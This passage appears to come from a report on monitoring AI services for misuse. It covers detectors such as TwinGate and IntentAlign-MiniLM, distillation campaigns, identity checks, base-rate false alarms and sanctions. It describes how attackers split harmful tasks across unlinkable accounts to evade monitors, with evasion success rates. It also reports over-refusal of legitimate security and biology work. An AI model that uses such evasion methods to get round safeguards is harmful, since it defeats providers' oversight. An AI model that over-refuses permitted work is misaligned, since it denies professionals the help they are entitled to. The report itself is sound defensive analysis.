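Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that a provider sees only one anonymous stream of requests. Their dataset of about 3.62 million requests contains pieces of 8,681 harmful aims and about 250,000 harmless aims, along with about 604,000 unrelated harmless requests. The same three language models split both kinds of aim into pieces, so that the detector couldn't recognise the harmful pieces by style alone. The researchers kept a harmful aim only if an automated check gave the recombined answer its highest rating for being harmful and usable.

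During training, TwinGate's embedding model pulls together pieces of the same harmful aim and pushes everything else away from them. For one harmful piece i and another piece p of the same aim, the penalty is

loss = −log [ exp(z(i) · z(p) ÷ t) ÷ the sum of exp(z(i) · z(j) ÷ t) over all other texts j ]

Here z is a text's embedding and t is a fixed number that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. If a piece has several companions, the loss is the average over them. Suppose t is 0.2 and there are only two other texts, a companion piece with a similarity of 0.2 and a harmless request with a similarity of 0.6. The fraction is then 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 20.1), or 0.12, and the loss is 2.1. If training raises the companion's similarity to 0.8 and lowers the harmless request's to 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

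The method is asymmetric because it never pulls harmless requests towards each other. When the researchers tried a symmetric version, performance collapsed. They also included each complete harmful aim in the training data, to give its pieces a common point to move towards. In the ticket example, the questions about printing and marketplaces would both move towards "sell fake concert tickets", and so towards each other. Leaving out the complete aims made the results considerably worse. Comparing requests by meaning without the special training gave far worse results still, even with a much larger embedding model.

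TwinGate compares each new request with earlier requests from all users. It first uses an ordinary embedding model to check whether the new request is nearly the same as an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier decision, so that harmless questions don't trigger alarms just because many people ask them. Otherwise, it uses the specially trained model and blocks the request if any earlier request is close enough to it. The first piece of an attack gets through because no related pieces have been sent yet. In one test, the first block came at piece 2.65 on average, so an attacker had usually received one or two answers.

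TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful aims held back from training, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. An automated attacker trying to get around it succeeded 9% of the time, compared with about 99% without TwinGate. The attacker's success rate rose to 18% when it had full access to TwinGate's internals and adapted to them.

TwinGate compares each new request with every stored one, which Brown and colleagues thought would take too much computation. This is practical because the comparison is simple arithmetic that a graphics processor does very quickly, and no language model judges the results. One processor with 40 GB of memory handled up to 6 million stored requests with almost no loss of speed. At the test's rate of 1,000 new requests per second, however, that memory would fill in 100 minutes. Sun and colleagues found that they could merge similar entries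 and keep room for only a quarter of the traffic with little loss of accuracy. Even with merging, storing weeks of requests would take many processors, since a day's traffic at this rate is about 86 million requests.

TwinGate's false positive rate is low, but it is measured per request, whereas Brown and colleagues measure theirs per conversation. If someone sends ten unrelated requests and each has a 0.2% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance that at least one is blocked is about 2%. TwinGate's harmless test requests also came from general collections of questions and tasks, rather than from people with a legitimate need for the same information a misuser would want. A rule that blocks on one close match seems likely to block some of those people. Sun, TwinGate's first author, and colleagues later studied attacks that use unlinkable identities. Neither TwinGate nor a monitor modelled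 on Brown and colleagues' clusters stopped these attacks within strict limits on false blocks.

### IntentAlign-MiniLM

Liao and colleagues instead use two models. Their own model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, only finds earlier questions that may serve the same aim as a new one. A separate language model then takes the new question and the five closest matches, infers what task they would add up to, and classifies that task as harmful or not.

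Liao and colleagues began with MiniLM, a small, free embedding model with 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). Each round of training used two questions from each of 256 aims, and the model learned to place each pair close together and far from the other questions. The main training data came from DecomposedHarm, the dataset built to test cumulative judges, which had 1,548 aims, half of them harmful, split into 9,588 questions. They added 3,600 questions from another 600 harmful aims, and had a language model reword the original questions so that MiniLM couldn't rely on particular phrases.

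IntentAlign-MiniLM learns to group harmless questions as well as harmful ones, which is close to the symmetric training that ruined TwinGate's results. This probably works better for IntentAlign-MiniLM because it passes its matches to a judge, and a group of related robotics questions would help the judge recognize that the person is building a robot. TwinGate blocks a request for being close to another, so grouping harmless requests would create false alarms.

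IntentAlign-MiniLM placed 64.9% of the related questions among its ten closest matches when tested on reworded questions from aims absent from its training data. The best ordinary embedding model, which was more than 25 times larger, found 58.8%. The test used 1,102 questions from harmful aims and 903 from harmless ones. The final decisions depended heavily on which language model read the matches.

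| Judge model | Harmful questions caught | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 9.0% |

The largest of these judges raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most misuse, so choosing a bigger judge is not enough. Better retrieval might not help much either, because most of the remaining mistakes seem to come from judging the evidence rather than finding it. When the researchers gave Llama five questions that did come from the same aim, it caught 77.5%, only one percentage point more than with the retrieved questions. All four judges are small by current standards, and stronger ones might do better.

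IntentAlign-MiniLM's recall looks similar to TwinGate's, but the two aren't directly comparable because TwinGate's test counts an aim as caught if any piece is blocked, while this test scores each question separately. A method that catches three-quarters of individual questions would probably catch a larger share of whole aims. But a false positive rate of 3.5 to 14.4% is much too high for automatic blocking. A service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag at least 35,000 of them if the rate held in ordinary traffic. Liao and colleagues describe their method as a way to monitor and sort cases for further attention, rather than a complete defence.

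One experiment tested whether real traffic would hide the related questions by mixing the test questions with 50,000 queries from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. IntentAlign-MiniLM's closest match still came from the right aim 95.7% of the time. Adding just five lookalikes for each question, chosen because they were close in the embedding but served a different aim, reduced this to 77.2%. When questions from 24 competing aims were also added, the five embedding models tested found the right aim for only 51.3 to 62.2% of harmful questions, compared with 88.0 to 95.7% of harmless ones.

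The lookalikes were a particularly hard test for IntentAlign-MiniLM because the researchers used that model to choose them. Even so, a few similar questions did much more damage than thousands of unrelated ones. A busy provider will receive plenty of both, because millions of people ask about the same subjects for different reasons. Wrong matches can also harm honest users. If a monitor groups a theatre manager's question with four from strangers, the judge may infer a plan that none of them has.

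### Accounts that change together

In a distillation campaign, no small set of requests adds up to a harmful task, so a monitor can instead look for many accounts whose interests change in the same direction at the same time. Khilar (2026) built such a monitor in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. It summarises what each account asks about in a week, compares this with normal traffic from the previous four weeks, and looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal in the same way.

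Khilar developed the method on about a million WildChat messages, treating each scrambled internet address as an account, and kept 17 later weeks of messages for a final test. In each test week, 50 accounts belonged to a simulated campaign, and each sent about as many requests as an ordinary user. The monitor detected simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of those weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In the earlier development weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none.

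The main obstacle is that honest users also send similar requests at the same time, as when many students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline. A campaign can therefore be detected only if it stands out more than that week's most distinctive harmless group. When Khilar simulated researchers running a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts, an early version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

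The simulated campaigns were also easier to find because they made up 14 to 50% of the observed accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. A campaign of fifty accounts among 100,000 would make up only 0.05%.

Request content was much more useful when the provider already knew part of the campaign. Khilar's method identified 96 to 100% of a campaign's accounts when it started with 30% of them. The conditions were favourable, since the method was given the campaign's size and used thresholds fitted to the test weeks. But a provider that has linked some accounts through a shared payment card could use those accounts' requests to look for the rest.

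## Limits when accounts cannot be linked

A monitor needs a reason to link requests, such as a shared account, a shared payment card or an apparent common aim. A careful misuser may leave no such clue, especially if honest customers ask for the same things. In their August 2026 study of unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues worked out how well an ideal monitor could do in that situation.

### Linked accounts and shared answers

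Linkage, the evidence that requests or accounts belong to the same person or group, can be very precise. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts in DeepSeek's distillation campaign to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

Such evidence concerns who sent the requests, whereas compositional harm depends on who ends up with the answers. Sun and colleagues use "linkable group" for a set of requests that the service can connect, and "access coalition" for a person or group that can pool all the answers it receives. A fraudster who asks the four ticket questions from four unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over four linkable groups. If a homework app sends every pupil's questions through one account, the requests form a single linkable group but come from many coalitions.

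Anthropic found one reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation traffic mixed in among requests from unrelated customers. A provider that linked all those accounts to one network would still have had to work out which requests were for the same training project.

### Why the traffic alone is ambiguous

Sun and colleagues' central argument can be set out in five steps:

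1. Each piece of the task is a request that the provider ought to allow, because honest people need the same thing.
2. The harm comes from one party collecting all the answers, which happens outside the service.
3. The provider sees the text of the requests, the accounts they came from, their timing and its own earlier decisions. It doesn't see who combines the answers.
4. The same record could therefore come from one misuser with several accounts or from several unrelated people.
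5. A monitor that receives the same record in both cases will make the same decisions in both.

When accounts cannot be linked, nothing in the record shows whether the pieces of a task came from one misuser or from unrelated users. If the monitor lets all the pieces through, the task is completed only if one misuser sent them all.

Further analysis of the same record can't remove the ambiguity. A provider can compute embeddings, suspicion scores or draft answers, or examine the model's internal activity, but all of these derive from the record, so they come out the same in both cases. They can help a monitor recognise what a request would let someone do, but they add no information about where the answer goes afterwards. Evidence from outside the record, such as proof of identity or a trustworthy log of what someone did with a piece of code, could resolve the ambiguity, and the argument doesn't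 cover it.

Without linked accounts, a monitor cannot be certain that one person is behind several requests, but it can estimate how likely that is. If three accounts opened within the same minute and each asked for a different one of three matching parts, a single misuser would be the more likely explanation. Sun and colleagues let their ideal monitor use any such pattern. Their trade-off between security and false blocks also assumes that nothing visible distinguishes the misuser's request from harmless requests for the same thing. Nobody knows how often this assumption holds in real traffic.

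### What it costs to block the pieces

If a monitor can't distinguish a misuser's requests from harmless users' requests for the same things, it can stop the misuser only by refusing the harmless users too.

Suppose that in one week ten harmless people ask what security features tickets have, 40 ask about printing at home, 50 about resale sites and 200 about photographing goods. The fraudster needs all four answers, so the provider can stop the fraud by refusing any one question to everyone. Refusing the one about security features turns away the fewest harmless people, ten. If the provider instead tosses a single coin to decide whether to refuse that question to everyone or to no one, it turns away five harmless people on average, and the fraudster has a 50% chance of getting all four answers.

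A provider with many tasks to guard against can add up the cheapest piece of each. Let D be the number of harmless requests it would have to block to stop every task, and B the number it is willing to block on average. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, then

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

Sun and colleagues' data contains 91 tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests. To stop every task, the provider has to block 1,998 of those requests (D), or 17.5%, even if it blocks only the piece of each task that affects the fewest. That is about 22 benign requests per task. If the provider blocks 1% of the benign requests, B is about 114, so attack success can't fall below 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%.

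The 94% figure describes the worst-protected task, so it applies to a provider that wants to protect against every task equally. A provider willing to leave some tasks unguarded can focus on those it can stop by blocking the fewest benign requests. It can then stop a quarter of the tasks outright while blocking 2.2% of matched benign requests.

These percentages also exclude ordinary traffic. If one in every thousand harmless requests were a matched request, blocking 17.5% of the matched requests would affect fewer than two in every 10,000 harmless requests. A provider might accept that rate, but the refusals would all affect people who need those particular functions, many of them professionals.

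A monitor can stop attacks while blocking far fewer harmless requests when harmless users return in groups that the provider recognises. For example, if nearly everyone who asks about ticket security works for one of a few venues whose accounts have asked similar questions for months, a monitor can let those accounts through and refuse a newcomer. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues examined, this approach stopped every attack and blocked about 0.8% of matched benign requests.

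Results were worse when the researchers assigned harmless requests to accounts at random. A monitor that refused newcomers and blocked 1% of matched requests then typically left attack success at about 80%, and in nine out of ten arrangements the success rate was between 36% and 91%. Refusing newcomers also puts most of the burden on honest people who have just signed up. Even the favourable result disappears if an attacker can keep trying, because under any fixed low limit on refusals of harmless requests, the chance of eventual success approaches 100%.

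### Ten policies under a strict limit

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies: no defence, eight monitors that a provider could build, and one that used information no provider has. Several were adapted from monitors described in earlier sections to read requests without answers. Each policy was supposed to block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Some exceeded the first limit because the researchers had set the thresholds on separate tasks.

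| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on wording | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Granite Guardian, a general safety classifier | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters modelled on Brown and colleagues' | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative judge | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Judge shown descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
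| Ledger of neutral facts | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger of recognised functions | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Ledger with exact knowledge of functions | 0% | 22.34% |

Only the cumulative judge reduced attacks while staying within both limits, and it stopped fewer than one in forty. On a second set of tasks, unlike those used for tuning, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks through. The cumulative judge stopped nearly all attacks there, but it also refused 65% of the matched benign requests.

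The last row of the table explains most of this. That policy had exact information about which function each request would provide and used one ledger for all users, so it could always detect when the last piece of a task arrived. It still had to block more than a fifth of matched benign requests, because the pieces in its ledger had often gone to different people. With a separate ledger for each linkable group, it blocked no benign requests but stopped no attacks. The researchers also calculated that a monitor with information about who would receive each answer would stop every attack without refusing anyone else.

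A flaw in the test makes the table's rows for four of the language-model judges unreliable. All the matched benign requests began with the same stock wording, and these judges read only the first 400 characters of each request, which usually ended before the actual question. When the researchers removed the stock wording, all eight monitors did about as well as guessing at telling the attacker's requests from harmless ones, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.54. Most of the monitors could still separate requests for the relevant functions from ordinary traffic very well. The judges all ran on one very small model. A larger one would probably recognise functions better, but the results for the policy with exact knowledge show that this would help little.

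### How far the result reaches

The tasks were synthetic programming jobs, which the researchers ran only in a sandbox. They started with 500 and kept those that met their conditions for compositional harm in trials. The 91 in the main test also had at least ten matched benign requests for each piece. Tasks in biology or fraud may not divide in the same way.

The harmless users matter more, because the researchers had to invent them. There is no public record of who pools answers, so they had language models rewrite the attacker's requests for innocent settings and checked that the answers did the same job. As a result, many harmless requests sought each piece of every task. In real traffic, some dangerous tasks will include a piece that hardly any honest person wants, and a provider can withhold that piece while refusing very few honest users. The figure for a real service could therefore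 be far lower or somewhat higher than the 17.5% from this dataset. When Sun and colleagues cut the harmless requests in the second set of tasks to about one for each of the attacker's, the cumulative judge reduced the success of single attempts to about 40%.

Accounts that cannot be linked at all are also an extreme case, since even the well-funded distillers left payment records and technical traces. But a person who needs only four accounts would leave fewer traces, and a provider has less reason to investigate four quiet accounts than 24,000 busy ones.

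The better results for monitors that can see the relevant history still stand. Cumulative judges and buffers did well in tests where the requests they read together were the ones whose answers went to the same person, and clustering helped where the pieces of an attack shared subject matter. Sun and colleagues say such defences remain informative where those conditions hold. They recommend that anyone testing a monitor state which requests it accumulates and why those belong together, and include in the tests harmless users who want the same things as the attacker.

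### Proof of identity

A provider can overcome this limit by collecting evidence that the traffic doesn't contain, or by making new identities harder to obtain. Identity checks may do both. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks the company is introducing for a few uses. An individual has to photograph a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, holds the images.

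A misuser who wants twenty verified accounts might then need twenty identity documents, or twenty people willing to lend theirs. This depends on Anthropic noticing when one document verifies several accounts, and the company doesn't say whether it checks for that. Four friends who each verify honestly and then compare answers would still pass, because a passport doesn't show whom its holder shares answers with.

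The checks exclude people whose only identification is a digital driving licence, an expired passport, a temporary paper document or a student card. These people may be honest, and some will be poor or recently displaced.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Trusted-access programmes withhold some abilities from almost everyone, including misusers, but make them available to harmless users who have identified themselves and been approved. The restriction therefore burdens professionals who need those abilities less.

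In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), OpenAI announced a programme of this kind for security work, which it now calls Daybreak. According to OpenAI, the Blue tier reduces refusals on some models for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. The Red tier covers authorised security assessments and more capable models, including some built for security work. Organisations can apply for either tier, but individuals can apply only for Blue.

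OpenAI's conditions for individuals include being at least 18, paying for a subscription and signing in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants go through a government ID check. The key makes it harder for a thief to use an approved account, so the provider can be more confident that the person it vetted is sending the requests.

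Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification. After OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the individual Blue users affected, apologised and told them to apply again, without promising to readmit them. An independent researcher who lost access partway through a project would have had to stop or use a model that refused more often.

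Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense. Anthropic considers what an organisation does, whether this can be confirmed, and whether anyone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It works with the US government to review every applicant for the highest tier, so a security team outside the US may depend on the judgement of a government it has no say in.

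By default, Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data and have people review automated flags. The company can therefore search members' history as well as identify them. Some organisations already exempt from data retention can take part without allowing it.

Both companies limit what members can do for their own customers. OpenAI bars Daybreak from customer-facing products. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff do security work for clients, but not yet from firms that want to build the restricted abilities into a product. These rules make sense if the aim is to link requests to the people who make them, because a product would put strangers' requests under a trusted member's name. The rules also keep the stronger tools from small businesses that buy security software and have no security staff to apply for access.

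### Trusted access for biology

OpenAI's conditions are stricter for biology. Its application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is open only to organisations. The applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The terms also call for ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

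The insider controls address a gap in identity checks. A trustworthy university may still employ someone untrustworthy, and the university is better placed than OpenAI to notice because it knows what its staff are supposed to be working on and can ask them.

An institution's confirmation is also harder to fake than a purpose stated in a prompt. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report in which users got round regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. A provider would have learnt little from what these users wrote about themselves.

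The burden falls on biologists without a suitable institution, including independent researchers and perhaps small companies that have nobody to run an insider-risk programme. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". GPT‑Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, became available worldwide in September 2026, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) still limits it to eligible organisations.

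Neither company states in its programme descriptions how many honest applicants it turns away or how often approved users misuse their access. The programmes give the companies information they wouldn't otherwise have, but outsiders can't tell how well the screening works.

### Identifiers passed on by API customers

Vetting an API customer doesn't identify the people who use its product. OpenAI's safety identifiers can distinguish those people without naming them, provided each person's identifier stays the same across requests. OpenAI warns that identifiers don't carry over between its interfaces, so a customer that offers both text and images has to send the same identifier for a given person to both interfaces.

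OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* lets the customer send a session ID instead for visitors who haven't logged in. If that ID changes at every visit, one person looks like a series of new users, the situation Sun and colleagues found hardest to monitor. A person who uses two companies' apps may also appear as two people, because each company creates its own identifiers.

Services that sit between customers and AI companies now pass these identifiers on. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one such service, which sends them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, warns its customers that all requests without an identifier share one identity per account. A block triggered by one person can then affect everyone who uses that customer's product. Even with identifiers, a mistaken block on one person may be permanent,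 since OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

### Rate limits and private credentials

Sun and colleagues also suggest that rate limits and privacy-preserving credentials might help, but they tested neither. A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. It forces someone harvesting answers in bulk to open more accounts, and each new account costs money and may create another link. But the ticket fraudster needs only four answers and would never reach a limit that ordinary customers could tolerate. Honest heavy users, such as researchers running a large set of test questions, are the most likely to reach it.

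A privacy-preserving credential lets someone prove cryptographically that they have passed a check without revealing their name. For example, a trusted body might confirm that a person is a qualified biologist, and the AI company would learn only that. Such credentials could help people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and if each person could get only one, new identities would be hard to get.

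How much a credential would help a monitor depends on its design. If a person's credential looks the same each time they use it, the provider can build up a history of their requests without knowing their name. If it looks different each time, the provider knows that every request comes from a qualified person but can't tell whether several requests come from the same person. The second design protects privacy better but doesn't solve the problem of linking requests, though a misuser would first have to pass the check.

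### Sharing indicators between companies

If someone asks Claude two of the ticket questions and ChatGPT the other two, each company has a record of only half the task and can't see the other's. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing indicators, details such as internet addresses that help them recognise a known misuser.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most capable models, runs the main arrangement for sharing information between developers. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that all members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that they had shared such information. The update mentions collections of jailbreaks, and gives possible attackers and signs of cyber threats as examples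 of what members may share. The Forum set up legal and technical procedures to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

The distillation cases are better evidence that sharing helps, because other companies' reports supported some of Anthropic's conclusions about who was responsible. Anthropic now gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

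An indicator exists only after somebody has noticed the misuser, so a new account opened by a person with no record would not match any. Sharing is therefore most useful against large or persistent operations that reuse their equipment and methods. The Forum does not say how many indicators its members have exchanged or how many accounts these exposed.

Companies outside the Forum don't yet benefit from its agreement, although the Forum plans a trial with some of them, starting with other developers of frontier models. The greater risk for users is that a mistake could spread. If one company wrongly links an office's internet address to a misuse campaign and shares the address, several others may start refusing that office's staff, who would have no easy way to find out where the error began.

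## False alarms and what they cost

When misuse is rare, most of the people a monitor flags are innocent, even if the monitor classifies each conversation fairly accurately. How much this harms them depends on what the provider does next, which can range from delaying an answer by a few seconds to permanently closing an account.

### Why most flags are wrong

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who don't. One person in 10,000 has the disease, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. In a population of a million, the test would find 99 of the 100 sick people, but 9,999 healthy people would also test positive. Most people who go by the 99% figure alone guess far too high, because they forget how rare the disease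 is.

The same calculation gives the precision of a misuse monitor. If b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is both harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that is harmless but flagged.

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 65.8% and a false positive rate of 1.47%, the same as the clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues at one setting. The monitor flags about 66 harmful conversations and 14,700 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.4%, with more than 220 false alarms for every correct flag. This is only an illustration, because Brown and colleagues measured recall per campaign and false positives per conversation.

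Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations at the same false positive rate would still have a precision of only 0.7%. For half the flags to be right, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.007%, or one harmless conversation in 15,000, without losing any recall.

Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, the network's security officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

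Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. Research on people who run power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half its warnings are false. Misuse can then go uninvestigated even when the monitor flags it.

### How rare misuse is

Providers rarely publish base rates, but one news report allows a rough estimate. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users asked such questions in the summer of 2025, mostly about poisons. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users at the time, so this is very roughly one user in a million. The count leaves out anyone who escaped notice, and it may include people who were just curious or writing a thriller. At a base rate of one in a million, with the error rates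 used above, only about one flag in 22,000 would be right.

Other violations are much more common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026 across all its policies, including the rule against using Claude from unsupported regions. A monitor for fraudulent sign-ups could therefore be right about most of the accounts it flags, even with a false positive rate that would make most flags wrong in a search for bioweapons misuse.

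A provider can also raise the base rate by checking only accounts that are more likely to be misusing the model, such as those that share a payment card with a known misuser. The same monitor will then probably be right more often when it raises an alarm.

### Specialists and everyone else

Some false alarms affect people whose requests have nothing to do with misuse. A programmer who asks how to kill a child process wants to stop a program that another program started, but a crude classifier might flag the question as a threat to a child. A better classifier would avoid this mistake, because the meaning is clear from the text.

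Other false alarms affect people who need the same knowledge as a misuser. A biologist may ask how a pathogen spreads, a security researcher may ask how malware hides, and a journalist may ask how a fraud ring recruits its victims. A better model may not prevent these false alarms, just as it could not distinguish the novelist from the fraudster who asked about tickets.

Because there are few such specialists, a monitor can wrongly flag a large share of their conversations and still have a low overall false positive rate. The table shows two invented monitors tested on the same million harmless conversations, 1,000 of which are from specialists.

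| | Specialists' conversations flagged (of 1,000) | Other conversations flagged (of 999,000) | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 2 | 1,498 | 0.15% |
| Monitor B | 600 | 900 | 0.15% |

If a provider published only the last column, the monitors would look equally good, even though B flags most of what specialists do. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested ten policies by setting separate limits for matched benign requests and unrelated traffic.

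Mistakes about specialists also tend to recur. Suppose a provider uses monitor B and acts against an account after three flags. If the flags are independent, an ordinary user who holds 100 conversations has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being flagged three times, while a specialist who holds only ten has a 99% chance. Waiting for repeated flags therefore protects ordinary users from random mistakes but does little to protect specialists.

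### Reviewing flags in stages

A provider can raise precision by reviewing flags in stages. It first scores all traffic with a method that takes little compute, then runs a stronger judge model on whatever the score flags, and has a person review whatever the judge flags. The provider imposes a serious sanction only if the person agrees with the flag.

In this invented example, the low-compute score flags 90% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. Of the conversations it receives, the judge flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. The human reviewer then upholds 95% of the judge's flags on harmful conversations and 5% of its flags on harmless ones.

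| After this stage | Harmful conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Cheap score | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Judge model | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Human reviewer | 77 | 50 | 61% |

None of these stages is especially accurate, but they work well together because each one raises the share of harmful conversations reaching the next. About one in 10,000 conversations is harmful among those that reach the low-compute score, one in 560 among those that reach the judge, and one in 13 among those that reach the human reviewer.

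Staging also greatly reduces the time needed for human review. At five minutes each, a person would need about 90 hours to read the 1,081 conversations that the judge flags, compared with more than 4,000 hours for everything the first-stage score flags. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would still need more than 1,100 full-time reviewers on duty every day.

Using several stages lowers recall because each stage discards some real misuse, which then never reaches the later stages. The system in the example catches 77% of harmful conversations, even though each stage catches at least 90% of the harmful conversations it receives.

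### When the stages make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the judge model's 2% error rate applies to the harmless conversations it receives. The first-stage score has already flagged these as suspicious, so they are probably harder to judge than average. If the judge model and the human reviewer each wrongly flag 20% of the harmless conversations they receive, the human has to read about 10,000 conversations instead of 1,081. About 2,000 harmless conversations are then still flagged after all three stages, alongside the 77 harmful ones, and precision falls from 61% to less than 4%.

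Shared mistakes have the opposite effect on recall. If the judge would miss mostly the same harmful conversations as the low-compute score, adding the judge reduces recall only slightly, because the score has already missed those conversations.

Monitoring stages that use the same model are more likely to share mistakes. Brown and colleagues' monitor used GPT-4.1 mini with the same safety instructions for both the first check and the later review. The related conversations in the later review would help if they made an innocent purpose clear, but would help less if the model had misunderstood which security work the rules allow, because it would probably make the same mistake again.

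A human reviewer who reads only the judge model's summary can repeat its mistakes. Reviewers are more useful when they have information the earlier stages lacked, such as a letter showing that a client has hired the user to test its systems. Providers could ask for such evidence before they impose a serious sanction, although the request would also warn someone who is misusing the model.

### From a refusal to a ban

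The number of mistakes a provider can accept depends on the sanction. At a precision of 0.4%, the good done by one correct flag has to outweigh the harm of more than 220 wrong ones. That may be reasonable if the provider only delays an answer and the misuse could kill people, but a ban would be very hard to justify.

The mildest common sanction is a refusal. A user who gets one by mistake can rephrase the request or use another tool, but repeated refusals can make a product useless for some jobs. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many people who defend computer systems were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into Anthropic's new cybersecurity restrictions that April and notes that AI agents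 greatly speed up the work of red teams, the security staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A wrongful refusal slows that work and may leave the weaknesses open for longer, which can harm people who never used the model.

A provider can also slow a user down or offer a weaker model. OpenAI says in its help pages for the GPT-5.6 models that many recent risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology can trigger extra checks on everything an account sends, including unrelated requests. The checks are temporary, but new risky-looking activity extends them. While waiting, the user can retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI says that a notice about these checks does not by itself mean it has found a violation. Still, a biologist who asks about pathogens every day might rarely be free of the checks.

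OpenAI's earlier approach gave users less choice. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), the company's programming agent, Codex, sent flagged requests to the older GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, it sent all of a user's requests to that model until the restriction expired or the user resolved the flags through the trusted-access programme. Vaughan cites dozens of complaints from people who said their ordinary programming had triggered the switch. Users who missed the notice could have mistaken the weaker model's work for the best Codex could do.

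Warnings do no direct harm, but they can leave people unsure what to change. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer of business software complains that a warning did not identify the prompt or the rule involved, and points out that features such as login systems, backups and data exports are a normal part of the job. In another post, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user asks for a manual review and worries about suspension. Outsiders can't verify either complaint. OpenAI may have a good reason to say little, since a detailed explanation would help misusers avoid the next flag, but honest developers need the same information to avoid being flagged again.

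The next step up is suspension. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off an API customer's access to its most capable security models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. The whole organisation may lose access unless it supplies safety identifiers, which let OpenAI cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI mentions a seven-day period and tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner. Seven days is a long time for a business whose product depends on the model. OpenAI concedes that legitimate security work "may occasionally be flagged" and expects the safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic. As with monitor B, that portion could still include much of the security work.

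Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds for the whole account, so a business may receive a warning because of the combined behaviour of end users it barely knows. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, and members whose own accounts are in good standing then have to ask for a review.

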